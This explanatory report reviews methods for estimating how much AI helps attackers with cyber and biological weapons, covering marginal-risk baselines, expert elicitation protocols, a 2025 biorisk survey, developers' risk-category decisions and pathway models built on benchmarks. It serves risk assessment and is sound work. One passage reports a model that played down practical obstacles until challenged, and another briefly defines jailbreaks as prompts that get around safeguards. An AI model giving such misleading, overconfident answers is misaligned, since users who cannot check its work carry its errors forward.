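# Quantitative models and expert judgment as ways to estimate how much AI helps attackers

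## What misuse uplift is and where judgment enters an estimate

AI misuse uplift is the change in an attacker's chance of success, or in expected harm, caused by access to an AI system. The attackers considered are mostly people who might use an AI model to break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers estimate uplift to help decide whether a model is safe to release and how strong its safeguards should be. Some ask experts for one overall number, some model the route from AI capability to harm and fill in each value separately, and others run experiments. Catastrophic attacks are too rare for anyone to calculate uplift from past records alone, so every approach relies on judgment at some point.

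Uplift needs a comparison. The baseline is the level of success or risk without the AI system, and marginal risk is what remains after subtracting it:

marginal risk = risk with the AI system − risk at the baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk, with nothing subtracted. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a difference in risk is generally easier to measure than the total, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

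People often use "uplift" more loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects examples. The research organization RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant improvement from one model version to the next. The paper also criticizes the term for presupposing improvement, since AI access can have no effect or make people perform worse. The objection is fair, but defining uplift as a change in either direction meets it, so that a novice who follows confident bad advice has negative uplift.

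### The marginal-risk argument about open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for assessing the marginal risk of open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. It argued that researchers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts if they didn't state their baseline. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Dangerous text from a model is therefore weak evidence of added danger until someone checks what an attacker could get without the model.

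Kapoor and colleagues wanted any analysis of misuse to do six things: name the threat and the attackers, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defenses, give evidence of the marginal risk, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state its uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven published analyses, on dangers from spear-phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They acknowledged that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but it cannot by itself show whether open models raise the risk.

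In their two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of security flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexualized images of real people made without consent, because users could tune open image models to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then use the result. The first judgment explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. That assumption now looks less secure. Halstead and Righetti note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) that in 2026 AI models became dramatically better at developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of such flaws. Because capabilities can change this much, any estimate of marginal risk should include its date.

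The practice has been slow to spread. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

### Success at a task, success of an attack, harm per year

Discussions of uplift often run together quantities that can lie far apart. Success at a task is what an experiment can observe: the share of participants who complete a laboratory exercise, say, or who find a flaw in a test program. Success of a whole attack means that a real attacker gets through every step, including steps that experiments seldom reproduce, such as obtaining materials without attracting the police. Expected harm per year also takes in how often people try and how much damage a success does. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*,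 treat it as a product, which in the case of attacks comes to:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Halstead and Righetti give a very simple case. If an attack has a 20% chance of happening within a year and would do $10 billion of damage, the expected damage for that year is $2 billion. (No actual year would see $2 billion of damage. It would see either none or ten.)

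The size of the uplift depends on what is measured. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI raises the success rate at the hardest task in an attack from 10% to 30%, and that two further steps, which AI does not affect, each succeed half the time. The whole attack then succeeds 7.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. If there is one attempt every five years and each success causes $1 billion of harm, expected harm rises from $5 million to $15 million a year. The uplift is therefore 20 percentage points for the task, 5 percentage points for the whole attack, and $10 million a year in expected harm.

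The ratio stays at three throughout only because the example holds everything else fixed. If AI also helped with the other steps, or encouraged more people to try, yearly harm would grow by more than a trial of the one task suggests. It would grow by less if the people who gain most at the task were the ones who give up long before the end. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) separates laboratory success from operational success for a related reason, which is that someone who could do the work under ideal conditions may fail outside them.

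A ratio also leaves out the baseline. A fivefold uplift can mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is four extra successes in a thousand attempts, or from 20% to 100%, which is eight hundred. Researchers still report ratios. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), "efficacy uplift" is the expected probability of success with AI divided by the expected probability at the baseline. The human trial results in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) include 1.70, 2.53 and 4.16 times the comparison figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms when setting limits on risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

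Differences can also mislead. A gain of 0.4 percentage points sounds negligible, but it may be enormous if each success could kill thousands of people. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. An estimate that gives the success rates both with and without AI lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

### Which attacker, compared with what, behind which safeguards

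A beginner may gain a lot from a model that teaches an expert little, yet be unable to use an answer that would save an expert months. Developers therefore specify the type of attacker in their capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which concerned meaningful help to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, relative to the tools of 2021. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the framework of another developer, which chose a non-expert as the reference actor for weapons and a moderately skilled one for hacking. For both weapons and hacking, that developer's trigger is "material uplift", and it gives no figure for what counts as material.

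OpenAI's choice of 2021 amounts to a pre-AI baseline, the term *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) uses for a world without modern AI systems. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Williams and colleagues list other options, including human performance on the task, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They found that at least six of thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise describes developers as having no shared baseline.

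The choice of baseline can change the answer. If each of ten successive releases adds half a percentage point to attackers' success rate, every release looks almost harmless compared with its predecessor, but the tenth adds five points compared with a world without AI. Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, as does the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in its discussion of open releases. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), open weights make the problem harder to undo, because a company can quickly withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but a model with published weights stays available and so remains in everyone's post-AI baseline. The post-AI comparison can still show whether holding back one particular model would make anyone safer, but not whether the total risk is acceptable.

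Safeguards, which include refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access, matter just as much. OpenAI's framework calls for judging the likelihood of severe harm with its safeguards taken into account. Righetti's main figures leave mitigations out, and Halstead and Righetti assume by default that developers release the weights openly with no safeguards. A low estimate for a model with safeguards and a high estimate for the same model without them can both be right.

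### Where the numbers come from

Published estimates draw on four sources:

- A direct estimate is an expert's single overall judgment of a risk or an uplift, made without a stated rule for combining parts.
- A pathway model splits a route to harm into risk factors, such as the number of attackers or the chance that an attempt succeeds, gives each a value and combines them by a stated rule.
- An uplift trial compares people who have AI access with people who do not on the same task, ideally after assigning them to the two groups at random.
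- In a red-team exercise, people or AI agents take the attacker's part under controlled conditions. Such exercises are better at finding out what an attacker could do than at measuring how much AI helps the average one.

Much of the methodological argument is about direct estimates versus pathway models, which differ in degree. Murray and colleagues obtain the values in their models largely by elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts, because data on harm from AI are scarce. Righetti can use education statistics to count people with relevant degrees, but has much less evidence about how many of them would ever attempt an attack, and concedes that any single assessment "relies heavily on subjective judgement". An expert who gives one overall number may well have reached it by roughly multiplying some parts together. The two approaches differ in whether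 experts judge the parts or the whole, and in whether anyone else can inspect the rule that joins the parts.

Halstead and Righetti, who used both methods, observe that writing the rule down as a model makes it easier to see which factor two experts disagree about. But a direct estimate can reflect experts' doubts about the model itself. If experts' overall estimates differ systematically from the model's, the experts may think the model has the wrong structure.

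Trials and red-team exercises need judgment too. Someone has to choose the task, the participants and the comparison tools, then decide what success in a supervised laboratory implies about a person working alone and in hiding. Murray and colleagues treat trial results and benchmark scores as risk indicators, meaning measurable evidence for the value of a risk factor. They also rely on experts to estimate the factor from these indicators.

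### Ranges and simulation

An expert who answers "about 1%" may be nearly certain or may be guessing, so many estimates come with a range. A probability distribution describes how likely the estimator thinks the different possible values of a quantity are. A 90% credible interval is a range that, in the estimator's judgment, has a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. Righetti puts the baseline probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% credible interval from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold difference.

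Murray and colleagues ask experts for each factor's most likely value and the two ends of an interval, then fit a curve to the three points to get a distribution. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value at random from each factor's distribution, combines the values by the model's rule and records the result, typically repeating this thousands of times. The recorded results form a distribution for the output, and cutting 5% off each end leaves its 90% credible interval.

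Multiplying everyone's best guesses hides the spread in their estimates and can badly misstate the expected harm, though it is quicker. Suppose a probability is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The median is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, and nine-tenths of that average comes from the 10% case. Expected harm depends on the average, so two analysts who agree on the median can still differ severalfold on expected harm if they disagree about the highest plausible values.

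The simulation adds no information beyond its inputs. If it samples each factor independently when the factors rise and fall together, the interval will usually be too narrow, and Halstead and Righetti warn that such correlations become more likely as a model gains parameters. The interval also reflects only uncertainty about the input values, not about whether the model includes the right factors.

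### Three tests for comparing the methods

A method is reliable to the extent that it gives the same answer when other competent people repeat it, and the right answer where events allow a check. The natural way to check accuracy is to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. That requires many predictions with known outcomes, and large attacks are too rare to supply them. Repeating the work is more feasible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* separates rerunning the same analysis on the same data, trying a different analysis on the same data, and collecting new data, because a result can hold up under one of these and fail another. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioral sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original qualitative conclusion but only 34% closely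 matched the original number. Uplift estimates could easily show a similar pattern, with experts agreeing that AI helps attackers but disagreeing about how much.

Sensitivity to assumptions is how much an estimate changes when one defensible assumption replaces another. With a pathway model, an analyst can change a factor and see how the output changes. The assumptions behind a direct estimate are mostly in the expert's head, so the closest an analyst can get to this test is to reword the question or ask someone else. High sensitivity is sometimes useful because it can show which fact is most worth finding out.

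An estimate is useful for decisions if it helps a developer or regulator choose whether to release a model, which safeguard to add, or what to measure next. It may not need to be very precise to do this. Suppose the risk threshold, the level of estimated harm that triggers safeguards, is $1 billion a year. If every reasonable set of assumptions gives a figure between $5 billion and $50 billion, a rough estimate is enough to act on. If the figures run from $100 million to $10 billion, the estimate doesn't settle whether to add safeguards, however carefully it was made.

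## How experts score risk as a whole

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to ask experts for one number. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That is more useful than a vague warning, because readers can compare it with other forecasts and eventually with events. But the figure alone doesn't show how large an attack the experts had in mind, or why they chose 50% rather than 20%. Researchers have developed procedures for direct estimates that make both easier to see.

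### Choosing the panel and wording the question

Estimating uplift requires knowledge of both the weapon and AI, which few people have. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes specialists in the relevant field as the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. Participants also discussed skilled forecasters as a partial substitute, and language models that simulate experts. Forecasters are used to thinking in probabilities but may not know what tends to go wrong in a virology laboratory. Simulated experts are cheap, but some participants objected that nobody had properly validated them. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a panel simulated with the model Opus 4.1 ranked cybersecurity tasks in the same order of risk as human experts did, but its estimates were systematically higher, deviating from one human panel's by 12.8 percentage points.

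The question should describe an event clearly enough for a stranger to check later whether it happened, which takes more care than it seems to. Murray and colleagues ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given test task were the hardest that its AI model could solve. They have to define "hardest" as meaning that the model solves that task, and easier ones, more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder.

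*Scalable Delphi* describes a question that most of its simulated experts misinterpreted. The information sheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted an estimate of the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five experts on each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. That is the average over all successful attacks, including those that earn nothing. Rewording the question fixed the problem. The researchers found the cause by reading the experts' reasons, which is a good argument for collecting reasons from human panels too.

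Panelists usually receive a briefing as well. Murray and colleagues supply incident reports, similar historical cases and base rates, meaning how often an event has happened in the past. These figures may cause anchoring, where someone who sees a figure first stays close to it. They ran a small test of this on a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing twelve of their baseline probabilities. They secretly falsified three, along with the supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with plenty of data. A false figure for something nobody has seen happen would be harder to catch.

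### Delphi and IDEA

If a famous professor opens a meeting by saying "one in a thousand", a junior colleague who thinks "one in ten" may keep quiet. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s partly to avoid this. Panelists answer privately, a coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the panelists answer again, for two or more rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They argue that repeated rounds also reduce disagreement that arises only because people understood a definition differently.

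The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which the panel holds a discussion. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the steps:

1. The organizer recruits a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the problem alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organizer combines the estimates and gives each expert feedback.
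4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert makes a second anonymous estimate, and the organizer combines these.

Panelists use the discussion to share evidence and find misreadings, and they don't have to agree at the end. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) recommends the protocol for ecology and conservation, where projects can rarely afford face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator. Murray and colleagues adapted it to AI risk by letting panelists complete both rounds of estimates in their own time and by bringing in superforecasters to question the specialists' reasoning.

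For each quantity, an IDEA panelist gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Most people asked for a 90% interval make it too narrow. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the protocol lets experts choose their own interval and then say how sure they are of it to reduce this bias.

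Panelists will then have chosen different confidence levels, so the organizer converts the intervals to a common one. A standard shortcut stretches each side in proportion:

new lower bound = best guess − (best guess − old lower bound) × target confidence ÷ stated confidence

The upper bound works the same way. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2%, with bounds of 1% and 5% and 60% confidence in that range. The 90% interval then runs from 0.5% to 6.5%. The shortcut is crude, and for rare events it can push the lower bound below zero, so the organizer has to raise it to zero.

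### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the annual risk of some attack at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the average is 2.3%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average is the right basis for expected harm, and it is almost eight times the median. But about 86% of the average comes from one expert, who may know something the others don't or may have misread the question. The median would still be 0.3% if that expert had answered 50%. Some researchers compromise with a geometric mean, which multiplies the five answers together and takes the fifth root, giving about 0.6% here.

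Saeri and colleagues report averages and describe them as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight but keep each person's full distribution in the simulation, so a single expert who disagrees with the rest widens the final range.

Comparing experts' median risk estimates with and without AI can misrepresent the uplift most of them expect. For example, one expert might estimate that AI raises annual risk from 0.1% to 1.5%, a second from 0.3% to 0.4%, and a third from 2% to 2.1%. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, which suggests an uplift of 1.2 percentage points, yet two of the three experts expect only 0.1 points. Calculating each expert's uplift first and then taking the median avoids this problem.

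Roger Cooke, a mathematician, set out a different approach in 1991, now called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who perform better. Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the organizer knows and they don't. For each one they state a value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, another for 50% and another for 95%. These three values create four bins. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the true answers would fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, over N seed questions:

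calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly by chance alone. With twenty seed questions, about two true answers should fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. If nine do, with four below the ranges, five above, and the other eleven split five and six between the middle bins, the score is about 0.001. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

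Performance weighting makes sense where good seed questions exist. For AI-enabled catastrophes, those questions have to come from related subjects, such as laboratory results or minor cyberattacks. An expert who is well calibrated on those subjects may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of an epidemic.

### The 2025 biorisk survey

The best-known direct estimate of AI's effect on biological risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the institute called the largest study of expert views on the subject. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to Wish Pittsburgh. The experts included think tank researchers and heads or other faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories. Twenty-seven of the experts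 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% of the panel had a doctorate.

The survey asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how the answer would change under each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had shown a particular ability by early 2026. The median expert's initial estimate of the annual risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Some other abilities raised the median by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar estimates.

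The fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is an imperfect measure of how much AI helps attackers. The institute's 0.3% baseline is an unconditional forecast, so it already includes whatever help from AI the experts expected attackers to have by 2028. The figure for a world without AI could be lower. The 1.5% reflects more than the effect of one ability, because an expert who learned that AI had matched the virologists by early 2026 would infer that AI was advancing quickly in general, which affects attackers' other tools and defenders' tools too. Both forecasts may also include laboratory accidents, since the event was defined as a human-caused epidemic.

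An expert's unconditional risk has to be an average of the risk if AI passes the test and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each outcome is. An expert who said 0.3% and 1.5% could therefore give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3% even if there is no risk when AI fails. Models reached that level by April 2025, years before most respondents expected. The 1.5% figure therefore seems to apply now, though an expert who saw AI pass so early might also decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

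The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. The experts' individual answers can differ by much more. Righetti's smaller panel of six experts and five superforecasters gives some idea of how unsure each person was. For an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, the panel's median answer was 0.1% a year at the baseline, with a 90% interval from 0.01% to 1%. With AI that could coach both laboratory work and attack planning, it was 0.6%, with an interval from 0.1% to 3.3%. These intervals could overlap even if the panel was confident that AI would make such attacks more common, because they also reflect uncertainty about how common the attacks are in the first place.

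The survey also asked how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with two sets of measures in place. One required the most advanced models to be proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The other required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. So the experts thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk. But the survey described the measures in only a sentence or two, and real measures may have gaps that the description leaves out.

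### How developers assign a category

AI developers publish a risk category more often than a probability. Staff and outside advisers compare many kinds of test results with the category's written definition and decide whether the model meets it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) documents a decision of this kind. The company published it on September 1 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Version 5.2 followed in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced. The card uses two categories for chemical and biological weapons. A model is in CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, known types of weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It is in CB-2 if it can stand in for the specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier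 to developing new types.

The evidence on CB-2 was mixed. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. The biologists' median was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0, and no expert gave it a 4. A separate exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease suggested that AI helps more. General biologists working with AI did so well that graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of specialists.

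Anthropic decided that the model was not in CB-2, but acknowledged some uncertainty. Its published reasons were that the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, was badly calibrated on technical matters, and made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. These reasons address the definition, because someone who needs an expert to check the model's work hasn't replaced the expert. But the card's summary of its findings gives no rule for turning scores into a category, so readers can't tell how much better the results would have had to be to change the decision. Three months earlier, Anthropic had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

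The card's executive summary says that the company judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. The detailed section says that it is difficult to be fully confident, and that the company is being cautious by treating the model as if it had them. Both positions lead to the same safeguards, but someone who reads only "CB-1" can't tell whether the company puts the chance that the model has these capabilities at 55% or 95%.

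OpenAI went through a similar process for cyberattacks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out its highest risk category, "Critical", for its forthcoming model Astra. By September 1 it had decided that Astra belonged in that category. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites a perfect score on a public benchmark, strong results on a newer private one, and expert-led tests in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. This evidence matches the definition more closely than Anthropic's did for CB-2, but someone still had to judge that success against these systems implied success against "many".

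### What an overall judgment captures and what it hides

Direct estimates can use evidence that would be hard to put into an equation. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 would play down practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and that users who didn't know enough to challenge it carried its errors forward. A reviewer can reflect that in an overall score without deciding which risk factor it affects, or by how much. Murray and colleagues, who favor quantitative models, concede that a model that lists particular routes into a network will miss some, while an expert judging whether a state's hackers would get in can draw on a general sense of how such attempts turn out.

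Experts can also score overall risk quickly. OpenAI reached its provisional view of Astra within days of the evaluations that prompted it. By contrast, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single model of ransomware attacks, and the process took weeks or months. Careful surveys of overall risk take time too, but panelists with only a few questions can spend longer on each.

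Wording can remain ambiguous even after a pilot test. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, among other things, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Righetti treats about 12,000 deaths as equivalent to $100 billion. By that conversion, an expert thinking about deaths would apply a threshold about eighty times higher than one thinking about money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below the 10% line they use for comparison.

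Even when experts read a question the same way, they can give the same estimate based on different unstated assumptions. Two experts may both put the risk at 1%, one because many people will try and nearly all will fail, and the other because very few people will try but most of them will succeed. The first should worry most about AI that makes the work easier, and the second about anything that tempts more people to try. Having experts write down their reasons helps readers see these differences, if the organizers publish them.

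Panels are often small, and on a panel of three chemistry experts, one person's score of zero is a third of the evidence. Large panels reduce error less than their size suggests, because experts read the same papers and attend the same workshops. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an average over 46 experts is only about as precise as an average over two independent people. People who agree to answer a long survey on AI and epidemics may also take the threat more seriously than colleagues who declined. Discussion can hide these shared biases by producing agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after respondents saw both the results of a trial and each other's answers. Some of that was presumably learning from the trial and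 some may have been deference to other respondents, but we can't tell how much of each from the narrower range alone.

Conflicts of interest are most obvious in category decisions, where the company that wants to sell a model also chooses the tests and advisers and makes the final decision. A company can still decide against its commercial interest, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra its highest rating and delayed parts of the release. Biosecurity researchers can have the opposite incentive, because they may gain funding and attention when people think the risk is high. Saeri and colleagues note that some of their panelists may work for organizations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. To limit the effect, they kept individual answers anonymous and published only combined results. Anonymity makes it easier for panelists to disagree with their employers, but it also means readers can't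 check whether those with a stake in the answer gave different numbers.

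## How pathway models turn AI capability into a risk estimate

A pathway model sets out the steps from AI capability to harm, which an expert giving a direct estimate leaves unstated. Nuclear safety is the usual precedent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes how the Reactor Safety Study, which US regulators published in 1975, broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities into an estimate for the whole failure. Engineers could do this because they knew a reactor's parts and most of the ways each could fail. Nobody has a comparable list for attackers, who can choose whether to attack and can change their plans when something goes wrong.

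In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks, published a detailed attempt to adapt the approach. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it. It has six steps: choose scenarios, split each into risk factors, set the baseline, choose risk indicators, ask experts how AI would change each factor, and combine the answers. For misuse, the model takes this form:

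expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

A model could combine the number of attackers and the number of attempts into a single factor, but AI may affect them differently. It might lead new people to attempt attacks or let existing attackers work faster.

The probability of success is itself a product, with one term for each step of the attack:

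probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose half of all attempts get through the first step, 40% of those get through the second, and 30% of those get through the third. Then 6% of attempts succeed. Multiplying the percentages is exact if experts estimate each one for attackers who have got that far. Attackers who pass the first step are probably better than average, so their chance at the second is higher than that of attackers in general. If experts picture a typical attacker at every step, the product will usually be too low.

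### Choosing scenarios and splitting them up

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. SaferAI took the attackers from a RAND scale with five levels, running from hobbyists to the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. With similar lists for targets and attacks, Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations. They favored attacks that had been common, dropped implausible combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. After several rounds of discussion with four cybersecurity experts, nine scenarios remained.

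The researchers had already left out attacks where they expected little help from AI, so finding uplift in most of the nine scenarios is not evidence that AI helps with most kinds of cyberattack. They also favored common attacks, which made them less likely to include new kinds that AI might make possible. Murray and colleagues think this is acceptable for a forecast of the next twelve months because they expect new kinds of attack to be a fairly small part of the risk in that period. Adding up the nine scenarios also wouldn't give the total risk. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds, because they leave out so many routes to harm.

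The next choice is how finely to split each scenario. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a test of AI ability. But an expert may imagine a slow, careful attacker when judging one step and a fast, careless one when judging the next, and the product of those estimates would describe an attack that nobody would carry out. More questions also take more of the experts' time. The researchers therefore stopped splitting once they thought an expert could estimate each part, and avoided a further split if choosing the subparts would introduce more error than the split removed.

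The steps in the cyber models came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' behavior into fourteen objectives. A scenario included an objective only if failing at it would end the attack. This rule keeps the multiplication valid by excluding steps that help an attacker but aren't necessary. It also means that each step either succeeds or fails, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who gets in unnoticed, although the first will probably have more trouble later.

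### Setting the baseline and choosing indicators

The baseline describes a world where attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test task used later in the process. SaferAI estimated it from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and one expert reviewed each scenario. Much of the evidence was two or three years old, which helped because the older figures mostly predate widespread use of AI by attackers.

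Good data on failed attacks are scarce. Attackers publicize their successes, while victims often keep quiet and can only report the attacks they notice. Estimating a success rate requires data on both successes and failures, so the baseline probabilities depend heavily on judgment even for familiar crimes.

Estimates of total harm also vary widely with the source. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline of about $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, about a thirtieth as much. The larger figure covers more, since it is global and includes spending on defense. If an analyst applied the same percentage increase from AI to both figures, the estimates of added harm would also differ thirtyfold.

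SaferAI then needed risk indicators from which experts could estimate the factors. Murray and colleagues regard uplift trials and red-team exercises as the most comprehensive evidence, but these are expensive, and the results apply to one AI model that developers may soon replace. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are cheap to run on every new model. The researchers wanted benchmarks that the best models were still far from completing, that other researchers took seriously, and that were relevant to the attacks. They examined more than twenty and rejected most, often because the tests were multiple-choice or relied on another AI model for grading. They settled on two:

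- Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions. Its measure of difficulty is the time the fastest human team needed to solve each one.
- BountyBench has 40 real security flaws from bug bounty programs, in which organizations pay outsiders to find weaknesses. The AI system has to detect, exploit or repair them. The benchmark has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had an AI model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and asked an expert to check a sample.

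The method needs these rankings because it represents an AI model's ability on a benchmark by the hardest task the model can solve. Real models may solve a hard task while failing an easier one, so the researchers had to convert each model's actual score into an approximate place in the ranking.

A bigger problem is that neither benchmark tests deception, which is central to the phishing scenario. An expert therefore has to use an AI model's skill at technical puzzles to estimate how much it would help someone write a fraudulent email. The two skills may well improve together, but the benchmarks provide no evidence of how closely. Murray and colleagues assign one benchmark to each factor because asking about every combination of scores on two benchmarks would require many more questions.

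### Asking experts what a score implies

The experts estimated each factor at about five levels of AI ability, with a benchmark task marking each level. Connecting these estimates gives a curve that relates benchmark scores to the factor's value. The curve can extend to abilities that no current AI model has, which a trial of existing models can't cover. Because few real attacks resemble a benchmark task, the experts were free to consider what else a model that solved the task could probably do.

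Nine of the 43 human experts SaferAI approached did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, using the IDEA protocol. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, which were instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional profiles. A human expert checked the simulated values for implausible ones. To save effort, the researchers didn't ask how AI would change a step's probability if the baseline was at least 85%, because even a rise from 85% to 100% would increase the chance of a successful attack by less than a fifth.

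The human experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. They also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark task became harder. Some of this disagreement may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. But nobody has yet seen how criminals would use an AI model that could solve the hardest tasks, so it is reasonable for experts to disagree more about it.

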